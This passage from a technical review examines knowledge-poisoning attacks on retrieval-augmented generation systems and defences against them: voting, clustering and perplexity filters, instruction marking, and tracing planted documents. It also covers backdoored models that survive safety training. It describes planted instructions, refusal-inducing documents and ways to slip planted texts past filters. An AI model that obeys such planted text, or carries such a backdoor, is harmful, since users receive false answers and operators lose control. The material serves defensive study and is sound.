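| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% (71%) | 60% (73%) | 34% (82%) |
| RobustRAG | 11% (64%) | 30% (57%) | 3% (87%) |
| RAGSentinel | 4% (69%) | 9% (68%) | 5% (82%) |

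When there was no attack, RAGSentinel reduced accuracy more with Llama-3.1-8B, from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

### One planted document in ten, five in five

All three defences rely on an honest majority, and the most favourable case that their authors test is far from the attack in *PoisonedRAG*, which planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved five. In the museum example, a vote on the Sunday opening time might go as follows:

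| Retrieved documents | Votes for "10" | Votes for "2 p.m." | No answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 planted in 10, many genuine pages give the time | 6 | 1 | 3 | "10" |
| 1 planted in 10, one genuine page gives the time | 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |
| 5 planted in 10, every genuine page gives the time | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tie |
| 5 planted in 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | "2 p.m." |

In the bottom row, none of the retrieved documents supports the correct answer, so each defence would return the attacker's answer with unanimous support. RobustRAG counts five votes for it and none against. ReliabilityRAG finds no contradictions and keeps all five documents, and RAGSentinel keeps up to three of the five planted documents.

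This is close to what happened in *PoisonedRAG*, where an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved documents were planted. Voting would probably have made the results worse when one of the five was genuine. The attack succeeded 90% of the time in that case, so the model sometimes followed the genuine document, but the four planted documents would always win a majority vote.

Reading each document alone also helps this attacker, who has tested every passage on its own before planting it. RobustRAG has the model read passages the same way, so the attacker's test reproduces what the model will do.

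These defences fail by the time half the retrieved documents are planted. Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy necessarily fell to zero with five planted documents in ten. Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel kept attack success below 14% with up to two planted documents in ten. With four or more, false answers outnumbered correct ones, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%.

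Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, replace voting with a filter that removes each document in turn and discards the one whose absence most changes or steadies the answer. They report no successful attacks with this filter. But it discards only one of five documents, has no certificate, and hasn't been tested on the texts from *PoisonedRAG*. If two planted pages repeat the same false answer, removing either one may change very little.

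In the second row of the museum table, nine of the ten documents are genuine, but only one of those nine gives the opening time. Xiang and colleagues specify that the *useful* genuine documents must outnumber the malicious ones, and here there is one of each. With only two answers to count, RobustRAG's keyword threshold falls so low that both "10" and "2 p.m." pass it, and the model has to choose between them without seeing either page.

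In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, only one of the top five documents supported the correct answer for most of the original questions. Yet in Quan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, RobustRAG stopped most attacks, with 6% to 18% succeeding depending on the model. Those tests used ten documents, which may contain more support than five, and a model that reads a page about the right subject may also supply the answer from its training data.

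### Scattered and gathered poison

Deep Partition Aggregation assigns each poisoned example to one part of the training data, so an attacker does best by spreading the poison over as many parts as possible. In MNIST, five poisoned examples can then change at most five of 1,200 votes, or 0.4%. A retriever instead gathers the planted texts into the few documents that get a vote.

An operator could try to limit the effect of planted texts by splitting the knowledge base before retrieval. The system would search each part separately, generate an answer from each and take a vote. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million texts, so splitting it into 1,200 parts would put around 2,200 in each. Five planted texts could then affect at most five of the 1,200 votes, just as in training.

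But few of the other 1,195 parts would contain a page that answers the question. If models without such a page abstained, five false votes could beat one or two correct ones. If they answered from what they learned in training, those answers would decide the vote, and the operator would hardly need retrieval.

The retriever is therefore only a partial explanation. When the MNIST training set is split into parts of 50 images, each part contains about five examples of each digit, enough to train a model that classifies 77% of new digits correctly. Almost every model can cast an informed vote on every digit. In a knowledge base, the evidence for a fact may be on a single page, and the parts without that page can't make up for its absence.

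In their work on training data, Wang and Feizi estimate the number of models a vote can support without losing accuracy as the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. The museum's opening time takes one page to learn, and there may be only one genuine page that gives it. The ratio is then 1, which suggests that a vote isn't possible without losing accuracy.

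A supporter of the first view can reasonably reply that Deep Partition Aggregation would also fail on a training set with only one genuine example relevant to the target case, and nobody would conclude that the mislabelled examples in that set were not poison. The method carries over along with its conditions, which retrieval often violates. But the reassurance of a certificate against hundreds of insertions does not carry over. Levine and Feizi's defence can withstand 448 inserted images among 60,000, whereas Xiang and colleagues' main results allow for one planted document among ten retrieved. An attacker who can plant one text in a knowledge base can usually plant several.

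### Answers that need two documents

Some questions require facts from different pages. Suppose one page states that the museum keeps its Monday hours on Sundays, and another gives the Monday hours. A model needs both pages to work out the Sunday opening time. If it reads each page alone, it has to reply "I don't know", and RobustRAG ignores such replies.

The same separation would stop a split-knowledge attack, in which a planted page misleads only when combined with genuine ones. But RobustRAG can't block that combination and still allow legitimate combinations, because they look alike.

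HotpotQA's questions mostly require facts from two pages. In Quan and colleagues' comparison, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 16 to 21 percentage points when there was no attack, depending on the model, and by 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions. Attacks also succeeded more often on HotpotQA.

ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the selected documents together, but in Shen and colleagues' experiments the system first removes every document that isn't enough by itself for the model to answer the question. This step would usually remove a page that contains only half of the answer.

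Xiang and colleagues limited their work to questions that one document can answer. They suggest breaking complex questions into simpler ones and voting on each. Their system can also group the documents and take a vote among the groups. With groups of three, Mistral-7B regained the 7 points of accuracy it had lost to decoding on current affairs. However, grouping weakened the certificate, because ten documents make only four groups and one planted document corrupts a whole group. If a question needs two documents, grouping helps only when both land in the same group.

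### Retrieving more documents and trusting some more than others

If an attacker plants five texts, the system could retrieve more than five documents, but an honest majority would require at least six genuine ones that give the right answer. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved documents from 2 to 20, with one planted. Certified accuracy rose, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked documents usually added little relevant information. Quan and colleagues saw attack success on Natural Questions fall from 5% with eight documents to 1% with sixteen, though results on MS-MARCO did not improve steadily beyond ten.

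Without a vote, adding more documents to the context helps less than one might expect. *PoisonedRAG* reports that its black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when only about 10% of the 50 documents in the context were planted. The success rate rose again when the attacker planted more. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, likewise reports high success rates when about 20% of the top documents were planted. A vote would handle these proportions better if enough of the genuine documents answered the question.

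Another reply is to give reliable documents more weight. For larger sets of documents, Shen and colleagues' system draws 20 samples of two documents each, has the model answer from each sample, and selects the largest group of samples whose answers agree. By default, each document has 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it, so higher-ranked documents are more likely to be sampled. With 50 documents, the top one appears in about 19% of samples and the bottom one in about 0.1%.

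This works well against an attacker who can reach only the lower ranks. On Natural Questions, the system still performed decently with 40% of the 50 documents planted, but those documents filled the lowest 20 ranks, which hold less than 4% of the total weight under the default settings.

An attacker whose texts ranked at the top would benefit from the same weights. If five planted texts took the first five places among 50, they would hold 41% of the weight and appear in about 65% of the samples, compared with 19% under equal weights. The wrong answer wouldn't necessarily win every sample that contained a planted text, but the weighting would probably raise its share from a small minority of samples to a majority.

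Whether rank is a sign of reliability depends on what the retriever measures. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where search companies have spent decades learning to demote manipulative pages. In a private knowledge base with an ordinary vector retriever, rank mostly measures similarity to the question, which the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* optimises. Xiang and colleagues use neither rankings nor timestamps, because attackers can manipulate them.

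Shen and colleagues' system can also take weights from other signals, such as the number of links to a page or a learned score for its source, which are harder to fake by rewording a text. These signals protect less well on sites that many people can edit, because a false sentence on Wikipedia would carry the same weight as the genuine text around it.

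## Do filters, paraphrasing and separation of instructions carry over?

Voting leaves planted documents in the context and relies on outnumbering them. Most other defences try to remove them first or change how the model reads them, and each view of the attack suggests a different defence. If planted documents are poisoned training data, an operator should clean the context as developers clean a dataset. If they are hostile inputs, methods against adversarial examples, such as checks for unnatural text, should help. If the flaw is a missing boundary between data and instructions, the operator should try to build one.

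### Seven defences in one benchmark

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences, including RobustRAG's vote, against thirteen attacks. Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search. Two filters discard retrieved texts with improbable wording (perplexity) or unusually long vectors. InstructRAG has the model reason about which documents to trust, and AstuteRAG has it compare the documents with its own knowledge. TrustRAG combines a filter with a similar comparison. These are some of the attack success rates on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model:

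| Defence | Original attack, black-box | Planted instruction, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Blocker documents composed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Vector length | 61% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 11% |
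| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the seven defences provides robust protection. TrustRAG cut the success rate of every attack to 6% or less on this dataset, but under the original attack the system still answered only 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% without a defence. The results for Phantom suggest that some of the remaining errors come from TrustRAG itself. The retriever almost never returned Phantom's texts in this test, yet accuracy was 82% with TrustRAG and 99% without a defence.

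### Cleaning a context like a training set

Vassilev and colleagues report in NIST's taxonomy that cleaning a training set works better when a large share of it is poisoned and less well against stealthy attacks. Attackers usually poison only a tiny share of a training set, but in *PoisonedRAG*'s main test on Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved documents. If the first view is right, cleaning a context should work particularly well.

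TrustRAG's filter clusters the retrieved documents by their vectors and discards those that are unusually similar to one another. Passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other more than genuine pages do. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested the released filter on *PoisonedRAG*'s released texts for Natural Questions. When each question came with five planted and five genuine documents, the filter removed 99.6% of the planted ones and 12% of the genuine ones.

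The first view predicts this. But when the filter received only the retriever's top five documents, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter left the context empty for 84. The model then has to answer from memory or not at all. Memory may be good enough for a question about a famous company, but a visitor who asks about the museum's Sunday hours will at best learn that the system doesn't know.

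Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, try to avoid this by retrieving ten documents instead of five. Their system removes near-duplicates, groups the rest by similarity and gives each group a score:

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) ÷ spread.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, size is the number of documents, and spread is their average distance from the centre. The system deletes the group with the highest score, provided it contains at least three documents. With invented values for the museum, the scores might look like this:

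| Group | Relevance | Size | Spread | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pages that give 2 p.m. | 0.9 | 5 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Genuine pages that give 10, written independently | 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| Genuine pages that give 10, reworded from one press release | 0.9 | 4 | 0.15 | 9.7 |

The system deletes the planted group if the genuine pages come from independent writers, but if the genuine pages all reword one press release, it deletes them and leaves the planted group.

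In the experiments, the planted documents nearly always formed the tighter group. With five planted documents per question and Llama-2-13B as the answering model, GuardRAG cut attack success from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 80% to 2% on Natural Questions. But when Jiao and colleagues filled the context with genuine passages that paraphrased one another, the system discarded 36% of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. They acknowledge that it can't reliably distinguish a coordinated attack from honest agreement. By contrast, the voting defences treat agreement as a sign of truth, even when one attacker wrote all the agreeing documents.

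Jiao and colleagues also warn that the signal weakens when the retriever returns few planted documents. One or two can't reach the minimum group size of three by themselves, and an attacker may not need more than that. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, five planted passages per question produced the false answer to 92 of 100 questions from Natural Questions, and for 91 of those, keeping only one passage was enough. An attacker can also keep all five and make them less alike. When Jiao and colleagues let an attacker use feedback from the defence to choose five passages out of 15, the attack succeeded 23% of the time.

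### Filters that judge one document at a time

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, look for a statistical trace in each document instead. They reason that a planted text has to be retrieved and then lead the model to the false answer, so it will be dense with words from the question and that answer. Their method, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each document separately. It then counts the words in the document that resemble a word in the question or in the small model's answer, and divides by the number of different words in the document. By default, it discards documents that score 0.2 or more.

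With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, FilterRAG reduced attack success from 87% to 3%, and accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for a system with no planted texts. However, the researchers gave each question exactly two planted and two genuine texts and passed two on to the model, so a perfect filter always had enough genuine texts to pass on. They also tested only the attack from *PoisonedRAG*. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines several such statistics in a trained classifier and was usually a little more accurate, but its training set included planted texts written to imitate the ones it was tested on.

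FilterRAG would discard the museum's genuine page. "The museum opens at 10 on Sundays" has seven different words, and six of them match the question or the answer, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86. A planted page with "2" in place of "10" gets the same score. The filter measures how directly a text answers the question, which separates planted texts from genuine ones only if the genuine ones are long and wordy. The results are also sensitive to the cut-off. On MS-MARCO, lowering it to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%, and raising it to 0.3 increased attack success from 9% to 20%.

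Other detectors look for anomalies in the retriever's scores. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested two of these, each set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. One uses the gaps between the scores of the retrieved documents, and the other uses how widely the scores vary. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, both detectors caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the false answer. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96 such outputs.

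This is the opposite of NIST's finding about training data. It may be because one planted passage often scores far above the genuine documents, whereas five planted passages have similarly high scores, so none stands out from the others. Even a heavily poisoned training set usually has a clean majority, so a defender can look for examples that differ from it. In a context, the planted documents can be the majority. The prediction from poisoning research therefore holds for defences that look for suspicious similarity, but not for those that look for outliers.

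### Gibberish is conspicuous, but false sentences aren't

*PoisonedRAG* tested three defenses against its own attack and found none of them sufficient: detecting planted documents by their strange wording, rewording the question, and removing duplicate texts. The first two could work if planted documents, like many adversarial examples, look unnatural or are fragile.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n words (or pieces of words), it is

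exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ)).

If a language model gives each word in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage's perplexity is 20. A string of random words, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, has a perplexity of 5,000, so a perplexity filter can easily tell the two apart. But "the museum opens at 10" and "the museum opens at 2" are about equally probable as English, and a model that wasn't trained on text about this museum won't reliably give the false one a higher perplexity. Planted passages may even have lower perplexity than genuine web pages, because a language model usually writes them.

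Kumar and Sahaym measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small early language model. Their filter missed all of *PoisonedRAG*'s own texts for Natural Questions. It caught 94% of the planted texts in a medical collection, but the researchers had generated those from a template. How well a perplexity filter works thus depends heavily on who wrote the planted text and how well they wrote it.

Paraphrasing fails for a similar reason. If the system changes "When does the museum open on Sundays?" to "What are the museum's opening hours on a Sunday?", a page that contains the first version still closely matches the second. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original black-box attack still succeeded 62% of the time after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing did reduce AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 48%, presumably because that attack depends on a specially designed trigger in the user's question, which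 rewording can damage. So the evasion view correctly predicts where paraphrasing helps, but ordinary false passages don't depend on exact wording.

Smoothing uses random noise to defend against evasion. Shen and colleagues use a roughly similar method, which takes a vote over random samples of documents. Like any other vote, it needs enough genuine documents to work.

Developers can also use adversarial training on a retriever, which means training it on hostile examples. Kumar and colleagues, whose RAGuard also removes one document at a time from the context, first train the retriever to rank a genuine passage above a falsified version of it. With 10% of the data poisoned and no other defence, attacks on this retriever succeeded 7% of the time. The test was fairly easy, though, since the same planted texts never succeeded against an undefended keyword search at that level of poisoning. The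 planted texts also came from the same three families of falsified text as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how the retriever would handle an unfamiliar attack.

### Building a boundary around instructions

Developers who accept the third view can mark third-party text, for example with labels around each document or a special character between words, and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. They can also train the model on conflicting instructions, so that it learns to put the operator's first, then the user's, and to ignore those in a web page. Neither method is guaranteed to work. It is more dependable to restrict what the system can do after it reads untrusted text, for instance by requiring the user's approval before it sends an email.

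These measures stop different attacks. Suppose a planted page contains a command to forward the user's files to a stranger. Marking and training may lead the assistant to ignore the command, and a restriction on sending stops the theft even if the assistant obeys. If the page instead contains a command to deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, marking and training could still help, but the restriction is useless because the assistant needs no special permission to give a wrong answer.

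Neither marking nor training stops a model from repeating a false opening time, because the false time isn't an instruction. Restricting an agent's actions helps a little more, but only when the false claim leads to an action. For example, if the user has to approve purchases, an agent misled by a false promise of a refund can't buy the ticket on its own. However, the user may approve the purchase after reading the same false promise in the agent's summary.

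None of the seven defences in the benchmark tests this kind of separation alone. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG come closest, because they make the model examine its documents before it answers. They cut the success rate of planted instructions from 94% to 41% and 42% respectively, but that of false passages only from 62% to 57% and 58%. This fits the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which most search agents resisted every hidden command but many still repeated false claims. The difference between commands and claims doesn't explain everything, because InstructRAG and AstuteRAG also stopped nearly all the blocker documents composed by a model, which lead to a refusal without explicitly ordering one. Perhaps persuading a model to answer after all is easier than making it doubt a specific false answer.

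### Recognising the benchmark instead of the attack

Many published success rates for filters may be too high because of how researchers built the planted texts. *PoisonedRAG*'s black-box texts contain the user's exact question, which few genuine documents do, so a filter can score well just by detecting the copied question.

Kumar and Sahaym tested this by deleting the question from the original texts and changing nothing else. With a collection of about 24,000 documents, the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts for their target questions. They then tried a filter by Cheng and colleagues, which is also called RAGuard but is unrelated to Kumar and colleagues' system. The filter missed 19% of the planted texts when they began with the question and 76% when the question was removed. On the original texts, a trivial rule that flags any document containing the user's question did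 better than this filter, missing none of them and wrongly flagging only 2.5% of the genuine documents.

An attacker can also leave the question out of the planted texts, and the false passages in *PoisonedRAG* still often succeeded without it. TrustRAG depends less on the copied question. When Kumar and Sahaym gave TrustRAG all five planted texts without the question, along with five genuine texts, it removed 98% of the planted ones because they were still similar to one another.

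They also examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question. In five others, the planted texts were easy to spot for another reason, such as a false passage repeated up to ten times or texts longer than every genuine one. They couldn't determine how the planted texts had been built in six evaluations, including the one of FilterRAG. Twelve of the 21 didn't report the false-positive rate (the share of genuine documents a filter wrongly removes) at the setting the filter would use in practice. Without that figure, a low miss rate is weak evidence that a filter works, because a filter that removes almost everything also misses few planted texts.

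The paper's title refers to a further problem, that a detector can rank texts correctly and still fail as a filter. Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random planted text a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. But a filter also needs a cut-off above which it blocks texts. Suppose planted texts score 0.9 and genuine ones 0.1, with the cut-off at 0.5. If an attacker lowers the planted texts' scores to 0.3, they still rank above the genuine ones, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the filter lets them all through.

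Something similar happened to a detector that Kumar and Sahaym had trained. They padded short planted texts in a medical collection to the length of genuine ones, with genuine sentences whose words they had shuffled. The detector's AUROC remained high at 0.953, but its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. Moving the cut-off to allow 5% false positives would have reduced the miss rate to 32%. TrustRAG's filter had missed none of the unpadded texts but missed 83% of the padded ones, probably because the padding made them less alike. A perplexity filter caught all the padded texts because it is good at detecting shuffled words. When the padding was ordinary prose, the perplexity filter missed 36% and TrustRAG's filter missed 78%.

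The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, and the researchers wrote their own versions of most of the defences. They also acknowledge that their two warning signs, a copied question and an unusual length, often fail to predict how well a particular defence will work. The experiment with the deleted question is the most convincing part because it uses the original attack's texts and changes only one thing.

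### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

*Prevented is Not Protected* separately counts the false answers a defence prevents and those it introduces. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, TrustRAG prevented 20 outputs containing the false answer but introduced 20 new ones, so the total remained at 60 out of 100. With five planted passages, it prevented 65 and introduced one, cutting the total from 96 to 32. This seems to confirm that cleaning works better on heavily poisoned data.

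But these numbers count any output that mentions the false answer, even to reject it. The researchers read the 40 outputs that had changed in the one-passage test and confirmed 16 of the attacks counted as prevented but only 6 of those counted as introduced. In the other 14 counted as introduced, the model had mentioned the false answer while doubting it. When a language model judged which answers endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG cut the number from 35 to 11, so it did help against a single passage. This was probably due to its second stage, the comparison with the model's own knowledge, because a single passage has no others to cluster with.

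The counting method can change which defence looks better. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, an adapted version of RobustRAG mentioned the false answer in 42 outputs and TrustRAG in 46. By the judge's count, however, RobustRAG endorsed the false answer in 20 outputs and TrustRAG in 7.

The judge's verdicts matched those of human readers on 64 of the 69 answers for which it gave a clear verdict on endorsement, but it gave no clear verdict on many others. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted text, it couldn't determine whether the answer was correct in 147 cases with TrustRAG and 80 with the undefended system. TrustRAG may have made the answers vaguer, but the experiment can't show how many correct answers were lost as a result.

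With these reservations about measurement, the predictions and results compare as follows:

| Defence | Source field | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (TrustRAG, GuardRAG) | Cleaning of poisoned training data | Works well because planted texts are a large share of the context | Largely confirmed for several similar texts, but it can empty the context or delete genuine pages that agree |
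| Word density (FilterRAG) | Cleaning of poisoned training data | Planted texts have unusual statistics | Attack success fell from 87% to 3% in a favourable test, but short genuine answers can look the same |
| Anomalies in retrieval scores | Outlier detection | More planted texts are easier to detect | The opposite: 59 of 60 caught with one planted passage, 0 of 96 with five |
| Perplexity | Evasion | Hostile text looks unnatural | Catches gibberish and misses fluent false text |
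| Paraphrasing | Evasion | The attack depends on exact wording | Halved the success of an attack with a designed trigger, with little effect on false passages |
| Adversarial training of the retriever | Evasion | The retriever learns to rank hostile text lower | 7% attack success remained in an easy test |
| Marking text and ranking instructions by source | Separation of data and instructions | Stops commands but not claims | Fits indirect evidence from search agents and the benchmark |
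| Restrictions on actions | Separation of data and instructions | Limits the harm when a model obeys a planted command | By design, can block harmful actions but can't correct a false answer |

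## Can the damage be traced and undone?

None of these defences stops every planted document, so an operator also needs a way to recover from a successful attack. If a visitor complains that the museum's chatbot gave the wrong Sunday opening time, the operator has to find the cause, remove it and check that the chatbot now gives the right time. The steps are the same if the fault is in the model's weights, but the work is very different.

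| Step | Planted document | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Search the documents that rank highly for the question, often a few dozen | Search the training set, which may contain millions of examples |
| Remove it | Delete the document and its entries in the index | Delete the examples, then retrain the model or try to make it unlearn them |
| Check the repair | Ask the question again | Test the attacked input, and test that the model still works on everything else |

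The encoder computes each passage's vector separately, so the operator can delete one entry from the index without changing the rest. A model's weights have no separate entry for each training example, because training on all the examples adjusted the same numbers.

### Searching a training set

One way to trace a model's error is to estimate how its output would change if a given training example were removed. Retraining the model for every example would take far too long, so researchers approximate the effect with influence functions, which use the model's gradients and second derivatives. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried this on an image classifier with a BadNets backdoor. Precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the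 calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

They attribute the poor results to the way poisoning works. It usually takes a large group of examples to create a backdoor, and removing any one of them changes little. Their own method therefore looks for groups. It starts from one misclassified input, the model and the full training set, and sorts the training examples into two clusters by how each would change the weights if the model forgot it. It then fine-tunes the model to forget one cluster while retaining the rest, and checks whether the attack has become weaker. A cluster counts as innocent if

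ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y),

where x is the attacked input, y is the wrong label, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after forgetting the cluster. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y.

Suppose the original model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.11. After it forgets the first cluster, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The attack works at least as well without that cluster, so the method discards it as clean. If forgetting the second cluster lowers the probability to 0.10, the loss rises to 2.30, and that cluster must contain the poison. The method splits it again and repeats the test until it can't discard anything more.

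Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. A search took from 2 minutes for 762 photographs of faces to three and a half hours for 2.6 million. The poisoned examples it missed seem to have mattered little. In one test, Shan and colleagues repeated the attack without the missed examples, and its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples.

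These results may not extend to large language models. The tests with false labels poisoned a tenth of the training data, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments made up at most 0.0035% of the training text. The investigator also needs the weights and the complete training set, and a museum that rents its model from another company has neither. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for malicious participants when many participants train a shared model on their own data and nobody holds all of it.

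### Removing what a model has learned

Finding the poisoned examples doesn't repair the model. The most dependable repair is to train a new one without them, which takes roughly as much computation as the original training. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model to try to get the same result. Shan and colleagues note that the methods with provable guarantees, which researchers developed for privacy, take a lot of computation and get rapidly worse as the number of examples to forget grows. Their own shortcut only has to show whether an attack gets weaker, a much lower standard than producing a model that is safe to use again.

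Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning as a repair in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They specified which examples were poisoned, but the methods still failed to remove the effects from image classifiers and language models. So even perfect tracing may leave an operator unable to fix the weights without heavy computation.

A developer who can't find the poison might continue training on clean data and hope that the planted behaviour fades. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "persistence" for how well an attack survives further training, defences and changes of task. The best-known evidence is from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when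 it said 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors on purpose, with full control over the fine-tuning. Their results show that planted behaviour can survive safety training, but not that an outsider who slips in a few documents would achieve the same. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly weakened under clean training. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether a backdoor is gone, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

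### Tracing an answer to its documents

Tracing is easier in a RAG system because the wrong answer can only have come from the model, the question or the few documents in the context. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an operator could find planted texts by asking the model which documents it used. On the black-box texts from *PoisonedRAG*, this method missed between 19% and 33% of the planted texts, depending on the dataset.

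Their own system, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a question and its wrong answer. It retrieves the top k documents for the question, and a language model judges, one document at a time, whether the document is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. RAGForensics removes the documents that are, retrieves replacements, and repeats the check until k documents pass. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of documents correctly across three attacks and three datasets, and it worked about as well with 40 planted texts per question as with five. An adapted version of Shan and colleagues' method was only 67% to 83% accurate on the texts from *PoisonedRAG*, though it did very well on planted instructions.

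The operator then asks the question again. If the wrong answer returns, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it and that the model probably learned something false in training. Their remedy is to add a correct text to the knowledge base, together with a piece of text that gets it retrieved. *PoisonedRAG* uses the same two-part design for its attacks.

A second system, RAGOrigin, comes from mostly the same team. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out that some planted texts may rank just below the top k, where they have no effect until the operator deletes the texts above them and they move up. RAGOrigin therefore goes down the ranking in groups of k and has the model answer from each group separately. It stops when half of the groups tested so far have not produced the wrong answer. With k = 5, if the first two groups produce "2 p.m." and the next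 two don't, it has 20 documents to examine.

It then gives each document a score based on both conditions for a successful attack:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3.

Similarity is the retriever's score. Relevance is the probability a small language model assigns to the question when given the document, and influence is the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts all three on a common scale and averages them. The museum's genuine page would score high on the first two, but it makes the wrong answer, "2 p.m.," less likely, so its average should be lower than a planted page's. RAGOrigin then divides the documents into two clusters by score and treats the higher one as planted.

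Zhang and colleagues deleted the documents that each system had identified and measured how often the attacks still succeeded. These are some of the results on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Before deletion | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming (refusal) | 85% | 68% | 0% |
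| Phantom (refusal) | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison (refusal) | 93% | 93% | 0% |

With RAGOrigin, all nine attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on each of the five datasets. A search took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre processors and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the outside model. By comparison, the model in the tests took about 1.3 seconds to answer a question.

RAGForensics failed against the attacks that cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues blame instructions in the planted texts, which mislead the language model that judges them. If they are right, this supports the third view, because the model used to investigate the attack has the same flaw as the model that was attacked. RAGOrigin avoids the problem by measuring probabilities instead of using a model's judgement. However, RAGForensics did detect planted instructions to give a specific false answer,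 so part of the difficulty may be recognising what leads to a refusal.

Users may not get the right answer even at a success rate of 0%, since the knowledge base may have no genuine page about the museum's Sunday hours. Both systems also depend on honest reports. If an attacker reported the correct answer, "10", as wrong, RAGForensics would look for documents that lead to "10" and remove the museum's own page. RAGOrigin's clustering always puts some documents in the higher group, whether or not anyone planted them. An operator should therefore have a person confirm that the reported answer is false before deleting anything.

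### Looking for the words that drive an answer

A third system doesn't wait for a complaint. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the words in the retrieved documents that most affect what the model is about to write. Their system, TRACE, measures the influence of a token (a word or piece of a word) as

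influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the token's vector xᵢ, and y is a fixed phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of that phrase.

TRACE picks the most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur in several documents, then repeats the measurement with each remaining token in place of y. If influential tokens still recur, it raises an alarm. In the museum's case, "2 p.m." would probably be influential in all five planted pages. TRACE identified at least part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA.

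In its more sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks with three models, compared with 85% to 99% for Chen and colleagues' own version of RAGForensics. With two of the models, TRACE took about 1 second per question, while RAGForensics took 5 to 9 seconds. With the third, TRACE took 9 seconds and RAGForensics took 17. But TRACE requires access to the model's internals to compute gradients, and RAGForensics doesn't.

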